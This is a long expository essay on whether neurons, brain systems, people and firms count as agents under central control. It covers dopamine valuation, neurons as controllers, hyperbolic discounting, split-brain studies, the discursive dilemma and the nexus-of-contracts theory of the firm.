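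Passing the dopamine axioms is also weaker evidence of agency than passing the weak axiom of revealed preference, because they test what a signal represents rather than what a system chooses. An accountant who tells a company each month how far its profit beat the forecast would satisfy all three dopamine axioms, whether or not anyone acts on the report. The results support treating dopamine activity as a consistent valuation, but they don't show that the neurons do anything to increase what they value.

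### A neuron that steers its own input

A neuron that acted to change its own input would be a better candidate. Moore, Genkin and colleagues (2024), in *The neuron as a direct data-driven controller*, propose that many neurons do this. In the simplest version of their model, x is the state of the neuron's surroundings and u is its output:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t).

The neuron's surroundings include other neurons and, through muscles and senses, the outside world. Suppose its target is x = 0. If a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, its best output is −(a/b)·x = −3x, where a negative output means firing below the usual rate. But nothing in the neuron specifies a or b.

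A neuron can choose its output using a record of what happened before. Suppose that when x was 1 and the output was 0, the next state was 1.5, and that when x was 0 and the output was 1, the next state was 0.5. Now x is 2. Twice the first record minus six times the second gives a case in which x is 2, the output is −6 and the next state is 3 − 3 = 0. So the right output is −6, and the neuron can find it without working out a and b. It wouldn't have to store each record, because running totals of how its inputs and outputs vary together are enough.

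This method fails if the neuron always follows its rule exactly. If the output is always −3x, every record is a multiple of every other, so the records contain no information about what a different output would do. In simulations, Moore and colleagues changed a and b partway through and later gave the state a small jolt. Controllers without random noise in their output often let the state run out of control. When the researchers added a tiny amount of noise, the controller learned a new rule and brought the state back to zero.

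This model neuron would pass Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, because it changes its policy when the effects of its actions change. The evidence that real neurons resemble it is indirect.

A connection between two neurons often grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. The strengthening makes sense because the earlier pulse may have helped cause the later one. The weakening is harder to explain, since a pulse that arrives after the receiving neuron has fired can't have helped cause that firing. But if the two cells are part of a loop, the late pulse carries information about the effect of the receiving neuron's firing. The model predicts both changes, and that the weakening will be smaller than the strengthening.

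Moore and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from blowflies, mice, salamanders, fruit flies and rats. A neuron's firing depends on its recent input and on its own recent firing, and both kinds of dependence can change when features of the input change, such as its strength or variability. Theories in which neurons only encode or predict their input explain why the dependence on input changes, but not why the dependence on the neuron's own firing does. The model might also explain why neurons fire precisely when the current into them fluctuates but erratically when it is constant, since constant input produces records that are all alike. The usual explanation is random noise in the cell's membrane channels.

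Moore and colleagues call each of these findings "only circumstantial evidence", but consider them strong support when taken together. The recordings seem to be the weakest part. The experimenters had cut the neurons off from the loop, so the cells could not have been controlling their input. One of the five kinds of cell carries signals from the eye, and Chklovskii, a co-author of the paper, doubts that it is useful to think of that kind as a controller. If those cells also adapt to their own firing, such adaptation is a poor sign of control. In the interview, he suggests that they may be "fooled into thinking" that they control their inputs. That would make them consistent with the theory, but the theory would then fit cells that control nothing.

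Chklovskii also argues more generally that neurons have to be agents because the brain has no central authority to tell each one what to do. He compares the brain to a market economy, in which people pursue their own aims under rules that make the result useful to everyone. But the atoms in a laser have no central authority either, and people don't think they have aims. The analogy works only if neurons have aims, and he says he doesn't yet know what those are.

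### When a part does well and the person does badly

Even if the parts of a brain were excellent agents, the person might not benefit. Ross suggests that economists could in principle model addiction as bargaining between the dopamine system and an inhibitory system that uses serotonin, though he does not present such bargaining as an established cause of addiction.

Let g be the share of evenings that a gambler spends at the casino. Suppose the dopamine system scores g and the serotonin system scores 1 − g. In John Nash's standard model of bargaining, two parties settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains over having no agreement. If the dopamine system would get d without an agreement and the serotonin system would get nothing, they maximise

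(g − d)(1 − g),

which gives g = (1 + d)/2. With d = 0, the gambler goes out every other evening. If the casino's advertisements trigger so many visits that d = 0.6, she goes four evenings out of five.

Neither system has made a mistake, and the dopamine system has done very well by its own measure. The gambler can't pay her rent, but neither system's measure accounts for that. Similarly, a sales team whose bonus depends on orders can have a record year by signing up customers who never pay.

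Ross has a reason to expect the parts of a brain to cooperate in general. As Davis explains it, they benefit from coordinating because none of them survives if the body dies. Evolution would therefore tend to favour arrangements in which they work together, although it had no chance to adapt those arrangements to casinos.

Davis thinks the approach leaves the person unexplained. He agrees with Ross that putting one body in a scanner doesn't show that it contains one agent. But he doesn't see how games among the parts of a brain could explain why a view of the whole person arises, since such games should concern only their own players. Ross relies on the idea that the self is a story that makes people predictable to one another, but Davis thinks it is unclear how dealings between people would lead the parts inside each person to settle on such a story.

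He also points to lives that change abruptly. If the gambler loses her job, recovers and trains as a nurse, her story no longer continues smoothly, and Ross seems committed to saying that a new person has replaced the old one. Davis suggests that Ross could appeal to the ways of telling stories that people inherit from their culture. A familiar story about ruin and recovery might let her describe both periods as parts of one life.

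His criticism does little to weaken the dopamine model, which doesn't try to explain persons. Ross himself holds that processes in the brain constrain what a person does without fully explaining it. But the criticism is a problem for anyone who tries to show that a person is one agent, or many, by counting the agents in the brain.

### Optimiser, controller or self-governing system

Calling a group of neurons an optimiser means claiming that a certain kind of model predicts its activity well. The dopamine system is a reasonable candidate by that standard. An economist who later found a better model could drop the optimiser model without having been wrong about the cells.

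An experiment could help settle whether a neuron is a controller. Researchers could use a computer to make a neuron's input rise when it fires more, then reverse the connection so that the input falls instead. If the neuron changed its behaviour and brought its input back to the same level, this would be good evidence of control, and the level would give some idea of its goal.

Self-governance in Ismael's sense requires more, because the neuron would have to steer by a model of itself and its surroundings. Moore and colleagues chose their method partly because an explicit model of the surroundings seemed too much for one cell. The running totals contain some information about how the surroundings respond, but the neuron uses them only to set a single rule. It has nothing like a map for comparing routes before taking one. A group of neurons can come closer. The fly's steering cells together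 hold a heading and a goal and compare the two, although no single cell needs to do all of this.

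## People

Ross and Ismael disagree most directly about people. Ross thinks people are under distributed control, and that researchers must model a person as a bargaining community for many purposes. Ismael thinks people can weigh the competing claims within them and act on the result. Two kinds of evidence seem to favour Ross. People's preferences change as rewards get closer, and nobody has found one part of the brain that clearly runs the rest.

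### Why plans fail on the day

A woman who would take £50 today over £100 in ten days may also prefer £100 in thirty days to £50 in twenty. In both cases she can double the money by waiting ten more days, but she is willing to wait only while both payments are far off. On the twentieth day, she will want the £50 instead.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains such reversals by **hyperbolic discounting**. In its usual form, the present value of a reward is

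V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is its size, D is the delay and k measures how steeply the person discounts. Suppose k is 0.2 per day. Then £50 now has a value of 50, and £100 in ten days has a value of 100/3, or 33.3. Twenty days earlier, the £50 had a value of 50/5 = 10 and the £100 had a value of 100/7 = 14.3. Her preference switches when the smaller reward is five days away and both have a value of 25.

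Impatience alone doesn't cause this. If rewards lost 10 per cent of their value with every day of delay, £100 in ten days would be worth about £35, and she would take the £50. Twenty days earlier, both values would be about an eighth as large, so she would still prefer the £50. Economists call this exponential discounting. Someone who discounts this way can be very impatient, but never changes their mind merely because time has passed.

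Pigeons reverse their preferences too, so reversals are a poor sign of whatever makes people more complicated than simpler animals. In an experiment that Ainslie published in 1974, pigeons could peck a key for a little food at once or leave it alone and get more food a few seconds later. Most of them nearly always pecked. Ainslie then gave them an earlier key that prevented the tempting one from becoming available, and three of the ten birds consistently pecked it. They stopped when the earlier key no longer had this effect. So an animal can restrict its own later choices without having told itself a story about what it wants to be.

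### Interests that bargain

Ainslie describes a person as a population of **interests**, each identified by the reward it aims at. Ross illustrates this with someone trying to give up smoking. She has a short-range interest in a cigarette and a long-range interest in not having one. Going to the bar serves the short-range interest, because she is more likely to lapse there, and going jogging serves the long-range one.

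These interests are not little people inside a person, and many don't last long. If no physical irritant is causing an itch, the interest in scratching usually fades when the person ignores it for a moment. The interest in browsing the web instead of filling in a tax return disappears once the return is finished.

Short-range interests have a large advantage when their rewards are close, so Ainslie needs to explain how anybody ever resists. His answer is that people treat today's choice as a precedent. Suppose the woman will face the choice between £50 now and £100 in ten days every ten days, and expects to do each time whatever she does today. The value of always taking the smaller sum is

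50 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …),

and the value of always waiting is

100 × (1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + …).

If she considers five choices together, taking the smaller sum is still worth more than waiting, by 89.4 to 87.8. With six, waiting is worth more, by 95.5 to 93.9. The later rewards together now outweigh the temptation, though she is as impatient as before. Considering the choices together would not change an exponential discounter's preference, because it would multiply both values by the same factor.

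On this account, a resolution works like a truce. A smoker who lapses loses more than one day's abstinence, because the lapse is evidence that she will lapse again. No central controller has to enforce the truce, so Ross can reasonably treat the resolution as distributed control.

But the smoker couldn't make this bargain without a record of what she has done and some idea of her future choices as a series. The record has to affect her decision whichever interest is strongest that day. That makes it more like the map on Ismael's ship than talk of bargaining suggests, although a shared record doesn't show that any single process weighs all the interests together.

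### Impatient and patient brain regions

A person's preferences can reverse over time even if each part of her brain discounts future rewards at a constant rate. Suppose one part halves a reward's value for every day of delay, another reduces it by 3 per cent a day, and she chooses by the average of the two. She values £50 now at 50 and £100 in ten days at 36.9, so she prefers the £50. With twenty days added to both delays, the values are 13.6 and 20.1, and she prefers the £100, although neither part's preference has changed.

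McClure and colleagues based their 2004 proposal of competing brain regions on scans of people choosing between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Several regions associated with reward were more active when one of the payments was immediate, and the researchers took these regions to favor impatient choices. Some frontal and parietal regions, which they took to favor patient choices, were active for all the choices.

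Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) instead estimated each person's discount curve from their choices and compared it with their brain activity. In the supposedly impatient regions, activity tracked the value the person placed on delayed rewards, and it fell with delay about as steeply as that value did. This suggests a simpler explanation of the earlier result, that the regions may have responded more to immediate payments because people found those payments more attractive.

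This is a good objection to dividing the discounters by brain region, though scans can miss groups of cells that are mixed together. It does little to weaken Ainslie's account, because the interests he describes are not parts of the brain. Ross distinguishes descriptions of how the whole person behaves in their surroundings from descriptions of the mechanisms inside, and says that the parts of one need not correspond to the parts of the other.

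Models with one agent can also explain a good deal of temptation. In models such as that of Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, a person has stable preferences but finds it unpleasant to resist. Suppose the smoker's utility is −2 if she leaves her cigarettes at home, −5 if she carries them and resists, and −8 if she smokes one. She leaves them at home. If she forgets to, she resists, but on a terrible day her utility from resisting falls to −10, so she smokes. One set of preferences explains all three decisions, although an observer might see two agents in conflict.

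### Control without a controller

Most explanations of cognitive control, also called executive control, assume that the brain has specialised modules for it. In *Control without controllers* (2016), Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden propose instead that the parts doing the controlling are the same as the parts being controlled.

 

They propose that many small units each do some of the ordinary processing and some of the control, and that control of the whole emerges from simple rules for how the units interact. They model this on insect colonies and groups of social animals.

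Such a theory has to explain how people do the Stroop task, in which they might see the word "red" printed in green and have to name the colour of the ink. Reading the word is the stronger habit, so something has to favour naming the colour. A control module might hold the instruction and strengthen the colour circuits. Without a module, the instruction might slightly excite many circuits that respond to colour, and these could then inhibit the reading circuits, much as eating and drinking inhibited each other in the earlier example.

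People resemble colonies less when the instruction changes. If an experimenter says "now read the word instead", most people can do so on the next card. They can also follow an instruction they have never been given before, such as to lift the left foot when they hear the name of a bird. Harvester ants change jobs over hours, through many encounters with other ants, and only among the jobs their species does. A distributed brain might manage the switch by broadcasting the instruction to all its circuits, but that leaves open how the right circuits respond to an instruction that is new to them.

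Researchers have not settled whether the brain has a central controller. Zink, Lenartowicz and Markett (2021), in *A new era for executive function research*, say that attempts to find control mechanisms in particular regions have not led to a breakthrough, and they favour a distributed account. *Integrative frontal-parietal dynamics supporting cognitive control* discusses theories in which the very front of the prefrontal cortex is an "apex" controller that can coordinate activity across the brain under a single goal. Badre, in *Brain Networks for Cognitive Control*, treats it as an open question whether the brain has one executive controller, several or none.

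The word "controller" may be part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues point out that cultural ideas about power and morality have become intertwined with scientific definitions of control. A region that sends signals to many others can easily sound as if it is in charge of them, when it may only be making information available to them.

### What happens when surgeons divide the brain

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres. The operation is close to the experiment needed to test for central control, because it removes a major connection and leaves most of the parts intact.

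In the classic experiments, which Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began in the 1960s, researchers sent information to one hemisphere at a time. Images from the left of where a person is looking reach the right hemisphere first, and images from the right first reach the left hemisphere, which usually controls speech. In one example, a patient saw "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. He said he had seen "dog", but his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, drew a fire. Neither response combined the words into "hot dog".

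Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this view in 2017. They tested two patients who could report, in speech or with either hand, whether and where something had appeared on either side of their visual field. But the patients couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery had divided perception without creating two separate conscious agents.

Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz suggested that the hemispheres might cue each other through the body. If the right hemisphere detects a light on the left and turns the head slightly, the left hemisphere can sense the movement and say "left". This would pass on one bit of information without a direct nerve connection. The suggestion fits the finding that simple facts about location passed between the hemispheres but the information needed for detailed comparisons did not, although this does not prove that cueing happened.

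Cueing between the hemispheres wouldn't show that they act separately. A dispatcher can direct taxi drivers even though they communicate by radio rather than through a shared nerve. Whether the hemispheres act separately depends on how much information passes between them and what that information changes.

### One centimetre of connection

In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025), Bekir, Hopf and colleagues tested three patients with a completely cut corpus callosum and a fourth, BT, whose surgeons had left about a centimetre of it intact at the back. In one task, a researcher touched one of the patient's fingers, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other.

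| Patient | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand |
|---|---|---|
| BT, about 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR, complete cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ, complete cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ, complete cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

BT passed every kind of test, including naming objects by touch with his left hand. The researchers had expected him to share only visual information between his hemispheres, because the surviving fibres usually connect visual areas.

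TJ behaved very differently. She said she felt nothing when an object lay in her left hand, although that hand could accurately show where someone had touched it. Her right hand couldn't arrange four blocks into a square, and she blamed her eyesight. Her left hand then built most of the patterns easily. It also copied all nine gestures a researcher showed her, but made only four of twelve correctly when the instructions were spoken.

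An outsider could direct TJ's right hand by speaking to her, but could not reliably direct her left. Her explanation of her difficulty also didn't match its cause, much as the announcements on Ismael's imaginary ship don't steer it. These are signs of divided control, even though TJ had one body and could presumably coordinate her legs to walk.

The study is small, and Gazzaniga is one of its authors, so it isn't an independent check on the classic results. The researchers stopped some tests early to spare the patients frustration. NR correctly named three of five objects in his left hand, which they counted as chance performance, assuming he had a one-in-five chance of guessing each. If he didn't know which five objects to choose from, three correct names would be hard to explain as guesses. NR also did equally well with either hand on the block patterns.

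BT's success suggests that the hemispheres can work together with only a small part of their usual connections, at least after time to adapt. He first took the tests almost six years after surgery, whereas some earlier patients with similar remnants had selective deficits within months of theirs. But a centimetre of corpus callosum still contains millions of fibres, and picking out one of five fingers takes only about 2.3 bits. So although the result shows that a small remnant can carry enough information for these tasks, it doesn't show how little a unified person needs.

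### Waiting to choose

People with intact brains also have trouble doing two things at once. In a typical experiment, a person names the pitch of a tone and presses a key that matches a letter on a screen. If the letter appears soon after the tone, the person presses the key late.

The psychologist Harold Pashler and others explain the delay by a **central bottleneck**. They divide each task into perceiving the stimulus, choosing a response and making the movement. Two tasks can overlap in perception and movement, but only one can use the choosing stage at a time.

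Suppose the three stages take 100, 150 and 100 milliseconds, and the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone. The person is choosing a response to the tone from 100 to 250 milliseconds. She has perceived the letter by 150 milliseconds, but she has to wait another 100 before she can start choosing a response to it. She therefore presses the key 450 milliseconds after the letter appears, instead of the usual 350. If the letter appears at least 150 milliseconds after the tone, she does not have to wait.

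The theory also predicts that if the experimenter blurs the letter so that perceiving it takes 50 milliseconds longer, the key press will come no later when the gap is short, because the extra perception fits into the wait. Making the choice of key take 50 milliseconds longer should delay the press by the full 50. Experiments with many pairs of simple tasks have found roughly this pattern. With enough practice, though, some people can do some pairs with almost no delay in the second task, so the bottleneck may depend partly on how they organise the tasks.

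A system can have a bottleneck without having a central controller. Cars have to take turns on a single-track bridge, but their drivers still choose where to go. *A Working Memory System With Distributed Executive Control* even uses findings from dual tasks and task switching to argue for replacing the "central executive" in a well-known model of memory with three interacting components.

### Ten bits a second

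Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people's behaviour has an information rate of about 10 bits per second, while their senses gather about a billion. Typing shows how the smaller number comes about. Someone who types 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, presses 10 keys a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the rate is

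10 characters per second × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

A similar calculation gives the rate at which someone memorises information. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. Someone who memorises an arrangement in six seconds takes in about 11 bits a second.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. In typing, pressing a different key changes the text, but pressing the same key harder, blinking or twitching doesn't. The rate therefore depends on the task. Pressing a key harder would count at the piano, because it changes the music.

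Critics such as the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei object that Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out the signals people use, mostly without noticing, to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. Including them would make the rate far higher. This is a good reason not to treat the estimate as the speed of the whole nervous system, but it does little to change the estimate for deliberate tasks. Zheng and Meister themselves distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles fast, detailed signals, from an "inner" brain, which works with the few bits needed to control behaviour.

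A slow output can come from a slow central process or from many parts that take a long time to agree. A honeybee swarm has no centre, and one that takes two days to choose among sixteen equally likely sites produces only 4 bits in that time. The low rate therefore doesn't show that everything passes through one narrow centre. It does make a centre more feasible, at least one that only selects among prepared options.

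### A point of view instead of a place

Ismael quotes Dennett's story about his first visit to London. Dennett went down some stairs marked "Subway", looked for the trains and came up on the other side of the road. He says searching the brain for a self can be like that. The searcher goes in along the optic nerve, looks behind every neuron and comes out along a motor nerve without meeting anybody.

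Ismael (2014), in *On Being Someone*, argues that looking for the self among a person's parts is looking for the wrong kind of thing. A jury room contains only jurors, but the jury can still reach a verdict, which belongs to the jury as a whole, unlike the jurors' earlier arguments. Similarly, she thinks the self is a point of view that a person's parts produce by combining what they detect and settling what to do.

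She describes three kinds of unity that this brings:

- **Synthetic unity** comes from putting information into a common frame, so that a person can walk towards the thing that smells.
- **Univocity** means having one voice, and with it a commitment to consistency. Two judges may contradict each other without either being at fault, but their court shouldn't contradict itself.
- **Dynamical unity** exists when the parts act on what that voice has decided, as citizens do when they obey a law they have voted for.

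This account is more demanding than the ship example suggested. The deliberative process has to weigh different appetites against each other and judge what is best for the whole system. Ismael says that the good of the whole appears as a term in the calculation. Her utility function has to help produce someone's choice, not just fit it as Ross's does.

Most of what people do involves no such calculation. Ismael counts habits such as driving or walking as a person's own actions because deliberation can take them over if necessary. Walking passes this test because a person can decide to walk more quietly, whereas digestion fails because she can't decide to stop it. The test is useful because an experimenter can ask someone to try to change what she is doing. It may be too generous, however, since many people with tics can hold them back for a while but may not regard them as things they do.

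TJ is a harder case. Her left hand worked carefully towards a goal, but the part of her that spoke couldn't direct it in the same way. If only the speaking point of view counts, nobody built the block patterns, which seems wrong. Ismael could more naturally say that TJ had two points of view that shared a body and some information. The number of agents in a body would then be something to discover, and it might not always be a whole number.

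Ismael allows for much of this. She says that the reflective standpoint is not fully unified itself, and that its control over behaviour varies between people and over a lifetime. Some people may act on whatever appetite is strongest, like a country with an ineffective government. These concessions are sensible, but they make her view even harder to refute, because a broken resolution doesn't count against it. The better evidence for her view is that people can use a fact from one setting to change almost any action in another, as the bird-name instruction shows.

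### Lives in segments

Ismael presents unity as something people achieve to different degrees. The philosopher Elijah Millgram doubts that it is always worth achieving. In *Segmented Agency* (2013), he describes a mainstream view in which agents are mostly unified and ought to be. On this view, agents bring their goals and values into one consistent pattern, and their decisions follow it.

He concentrates on Michael Bratman's version, in which a person's policies unify her life. A policy can settle which reasons count and how much. A hiring committee, for example, might decide to give great weight to an applicant's field and none to their rank. Bratman thinks a person's deepest policies represent where she stands because they last for years and regulate her other plans.

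Millgram objects that human beings often specialise in one activity and later move to another. Suppose a chess professional retrains as a nurse. She was right to exploit signs that her opponent was tired, but the same signs in a patient are a reason to help. She didn't derive her new standards from her old ones, and anyone who insisted on keeping the old ones would make a very bad nurse. Millgram calls such a life segmented, and distinguishes it from a fragmented life, in which a person's aims conflict all the time.

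He also describes a policy that controls a person's conduct without reflecting her beliefs. Some universities have honour codes that require teachers to act as though students never cheat. A teacher may follow the code in everything she does and still be certain that an essay isn't the student's own work.

All of this is compatible with central control at a particular time. The nurse may weigh her patients' needs as carefully as she once weighed sacrificing a bishop in chess. But it suggests that finding one control process throughout a person's life would not show that she had one lasting set of aims, or that something had gone wrong if her aims changed.

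### Where Ross and Ismael differ

Ross would count the chess player and the nurse as different economic agents, because their preferences differ. Ismael could count them as one person whose memory joins the two careers. Ross and Ismael could agree about everything that happened in her life and brain and still count differently. The same is true of the person who saves on Sunday and spends on Friday. No experiment will settle these disagreements, because they are about what the word "agent" means.

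Part of the dispute arises because Ross describes competing interests while Ismael describes coordinated limbs. But Ismael also says that deliberation can judge between competing appetites, so she is also making a claim about the conflicts Ross describes.

Ross comes closer to her view than his comparison with countries suggests. He allows that people have a kind of top-down control that arises when they interpret themselves as having beliefs and goals, and he describes selves as devices for integrating the bargaining community inside a person. He also discusses research in which brain scans predicted which investors would abandon their portfolios too soon after a run of losses. He says a broker who learned that she had this kind of brain might rely more on her computer model. Ross uses the example to show that a person is more than her brain. It is also a good example of self-governance,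 since the broker uses a fact about herself to prevent a mistake.

Ross and Ismael may still disagree about how much deliberation matters. Ross says that patterns of human behaviour are mainly social and that individual willpower isn't their main cause. Ismael claims only that deliberation plays some part, so both could be right. To find out how large that part is, researchers would have to change people's plans but not their surroundings, then see how often their behaviour changed.

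A second factual question is what keeps people consistent. Ross attributes much of this consistency to other people, who reward those who stay in character. If he is right, someone who moves to a city where nobody knows her should find it easier to abandon her old commitments. If her consistency comes mainly from her own memory and planning, she should keep most of them. Moving also takes away the familiar places and routines that trigger habits, so abandoned commitments alone wouldn't show that Ross is right.

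It is harder to find out whether interests bargain or a single process weighs them. Suppose the smoker allows herself one cigarette every Saturday. That could be a compromise between two interests, neither strong enough to override the other. It could also be the plan of someone who knows that a total ban would fail. Her behaviour might be the same in both cases, so researchers would have to trace how the competing interests affect each other in the brain. They still disagree about what a controller in the brain is.

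## Firms

A firm with a head office looks like an easy case for the central-control test. In Ismael's example, a legislature gets bullets off Walmart's shelves with one order to the company's central office. If 4,000 independent gun shops sold the bullets instead, the legislature would have no central office to give an order to. It could tax ammunition or threaten each shopkeeper with a fine, then wait to see how the shopkeepers responded. Ismael compares a free market to an insect colony in this respect, and thinks we should take talk of the market's goals no more literally than talk of the colony's.

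Her example is hypothetical, and a real head office may control less than its name implies. In many fast-food chains, separate owners run the restaurants under a franchise contract. Head office can change the sauce recipe everywhere but may have no power over the cooks' wages, so control can be central for recipes but not for pay. Ismael expects mixtures like this. She also mentions that a small business, such as a dentist's office, may arrive at a stable structure by trial and error, so even a firm's chain of command may have no designer.

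### A company at odds with itself

A head office doesn't guarantee that the parts of a firm work together. Suppose one division of a company makes coffee machines and another makes the capsules that fit them. Every customer buys a machine and a supply of capsules. If the divisions add m and c pounds to their costs, the company gets 120 − m − c thousand customers. Head office lets each division's manager set her own price and pays her according to her division's profit. The machine manager therefore maximises

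m(120 − m − c),

which gives m = (120 − c)/2. The capsule manager does the same with m and c swapped, and both settle on a mark-up of £40. The company gets 40,000 customers and earns £3.2 million. With a combined mark-up of £60 instead of £80, it would have had 60,000 customers and earned £3.6 million. Whenever one manager raises her price, she drives away customers who would also have bought from the other division, but that loss doesn't affect her pay.

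The two mark-ups maximise m · c · (120 − m − c) rather than the company's profit, and the same formula would work with another number in place of 120. Nobody in the company cares about this quantity, but it is a utility function that fits the company's choices, so Ross's definition would allow an economist to treat the company as one agent with a peculiar goal. Ismael would look for the process that sets the prices and find two managers. The company has no centre for prices, although it may have a point of contact, since a regulator could order head office to make the combination cheaper.

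### Three directors and three propositions

*Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, gives the best-known account of groups as agents. It defines an agent as a system that represents how things are, has some specification of how they should be, and acts to make the world match that specification. Its simplest example is a small robot that watches a table and sets any fallen cylinder upright. A group can also be an agent under this definition, because the definition doesn't specify what the system is made of.

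The philosopher Isaac Levi (1982) pointed out that theorists already treated firms as decision-makers, both when describing behaviour and when prescribing it, and that the law often counts corporations as persons. List and Pettit asked what a group must do to deserve this treatment. Its judgements must be consistent enough to act on, and majority voting does not always make them so.

Suppose the coffee company's three directors are considering whether head office should take over pricing. They all agree that it should if and only if the divisions' prices are losing the company money and head office knows enough to set better ones.

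| | The divisions' prices lose money | Head office could set better ones | Head office should take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the board, voting on one proposition at a time, has accepted both conditions for a takeover and rejected the takeover. List and Pettit call this the **discursive dilemma**. The idea grew out of work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on courts with several judges.

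A different way of counting wouldn't help. Suppose the board decides on each proposition only by how many directors accept it, and applies the same rule to every proposition and its denial. Two directors accept that the prices lose money, two accept that head office could do better, and two deny that it should take over. The opposite of each of these views has one supporter. The board then has four possible rules:

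- **Accept views with two supporters but not views with one.** This is majority voting, which produced the contradiction.
- **Accept views with one supporter but not views with two.** The board denies both conditions for a takeover and takes over anyway.
- **Accept both.** The board accepts every proposition along with its denial.
- **Accept neither.** The board has no view on anything.

List and Pettit proved a more general version of this result in 2002. The board can escape it only by giving up one of the requirements, for example by letting Anna decide everything or by treating some propositions differently from others.

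If the directors vote only on the two conditions and accept whatever follows, head office takes over pricing, although two of the three directors oppose this. If they vote only on the takeover, the divisions keep control of prices, but the board has no agreed reason for its decision, and so no basis for deciding next month whether to train the managers in pricing.

The directors can also take a trial vote on all three propositions, notice the conflict and reconsider the whole set. They then have to reverse at least one of the majority's judgements. So the group's view of a proposition can't always match the majority's, because it has to depend partly on how the group judges other propositions. List and Pettit conclude that a group agent's attitudes have some independence from those of its members. This independence is fairly modest, since the members' opinions and the group's procedure may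 still determine everything the group thinks.

In practice, the votes may be months apart. The board might accept in January that the prices lose money, accept in March that head office could do better, and reject the takeover in June. It may not notice the contradiction unless someone reads the minutes. If the board uses the minutes to check new judgements against old ones, they serve part of the function of the map on Ismael's ship.

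But a consistent board isn't enough to make the company an agent. If the board orders a takeover and the division managers keep setting their own prices, the board's judgements are consistent but don't guide what the company does. List and Pettit's definition requires action as well as judgement, so applying it to a firm means checking whether employees carry out the board's decisions. The coffee company might be one agent when it buys a factory but not when it prices a capsule.

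### A firm as a set of contracts

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) deny that firms have goals. They describe a firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus (a connecting point) for contracts among individuals. Workers, lenders, suppliers and shareholders each want something different, and the firm's behaviour results from the balance they reach. We don't think of the wheat market as a person with intentions, and Jensen and Meckling think we shouldn't think of a firm that way either. So they regard a firm and a market as the same sort of thing, whereas Ismael contrasts them.

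Their theory explains what firms do by what individuals want. Suppose a founder who owns all of a company is choosing furniture for her office, and furniture that costs F thousand pounds is worth 4√F thousand pounds to her. She maximises 4√F − F, so she spends £4,000 on furniture worth £8,000 to her. If she sells half the company, she bears only half the cost. She then maximises 4√F − F/2 and spends £16,000 on furniture worth £16,000 to her, which eliminates the £4,000 gain.

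If the buyers expect this, they will pay £6,000 less for their half, because their share of the bill rises from £2,000 to £8,000. The founder is then £4,000 worse off than if she could have promised to keep spending £4,000, so she would pay an auditor up to £4,000 to hold her to that promise. Jensen and Meckling call such losses, together with the cost of preventing them, **agency costs**. ("Agent" here means someone who acts on another's behalf, unlike in the central-control test.) This explanation refers to the aims of the founder and the buyers, but not to any aims of the company.

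The coffee company wouldn't puzzle them either, because its managers do what their contracts reward. If the company instead paid each manager a share of total profit, each would want m + c to equal 60. The company would then price like a single profit-maximiser, although no process set both prices. Someone with only the price list couldn't tell whether the managers had a new bonus scheme or head office had taken over pricing. Whoever wrote the scheme would still influence the prices without setting them, much as the brain's slower circuits influence an eye reflex.

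Many economists have held that there is no firm beyond its parts. Gindis (2009) argues that the two dominant economic theories of the firm, the nexus of contracts and the collection of assets, are versions of the same view. They either deny that the firm exists, treating it as a legal fiction or a shorthand, or reduce it to an aggregate of things such as contracts and individual owners.

The law creates a difficulty for the first of these moves. Jensen and Meckling's account relies on contracts, and a contract needs parties. When a supermarket chain rents a building, the landlord's contract is with the company. That contract remains in force even if every shareholder sells and every employee leaves, so it is hard to see any of them as the landlord's counterparty. The company is therefore more than a convenient way of talking about the people in it. But this doesn't make it an agent, because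 a company with no staff can be a legal person without pursuing any goal.

Contracts can also create a centre. An employment contract usually requires an employee to follow reasonable instructions that nobody has thought of yet. A taxi company can send an employed driver to the station at ten and to the hospital at eleven, but it may have to offer an independent driver more money for each trip. Jensen and Meckling see little point in distinguishing the inside of a firm from the outside, but this authority to give instructions is a difference between the two. If a firm's contracts let one office collect reports and issue orders, the firm passes the central-control test, even if everyone signed for selfish reasons.

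### Discipline from outside

The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn (1994) offer a reason to treat firms as rational agents without looking inside them. *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (Protevi 2016) sets out their argument. Most philosophers read rational choice theory, which explains behaviour as the best way to satisfy preferences, as a theory about people's minds. Satz and Ferejohn think it need not be read this way. The theory often works because an agent's surroundings leave few ways to succeed.

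Suppose a rival starts selling equally good coffee machines and capsules at a combined mark-up of £60. The divided company, whose mark-up is £80, loses customers. It might introduce a new bonus scheme, let head office set the price or copy the rival. If it does nothing, it may go out of business. After a few years, the surviving companies have mark-ups of about £60 or less, and an economist can predict this without knowing how any of them makes decisions. If the company has a patent that keeps rivals out, its divisions can go on overcharging until the patent expires.

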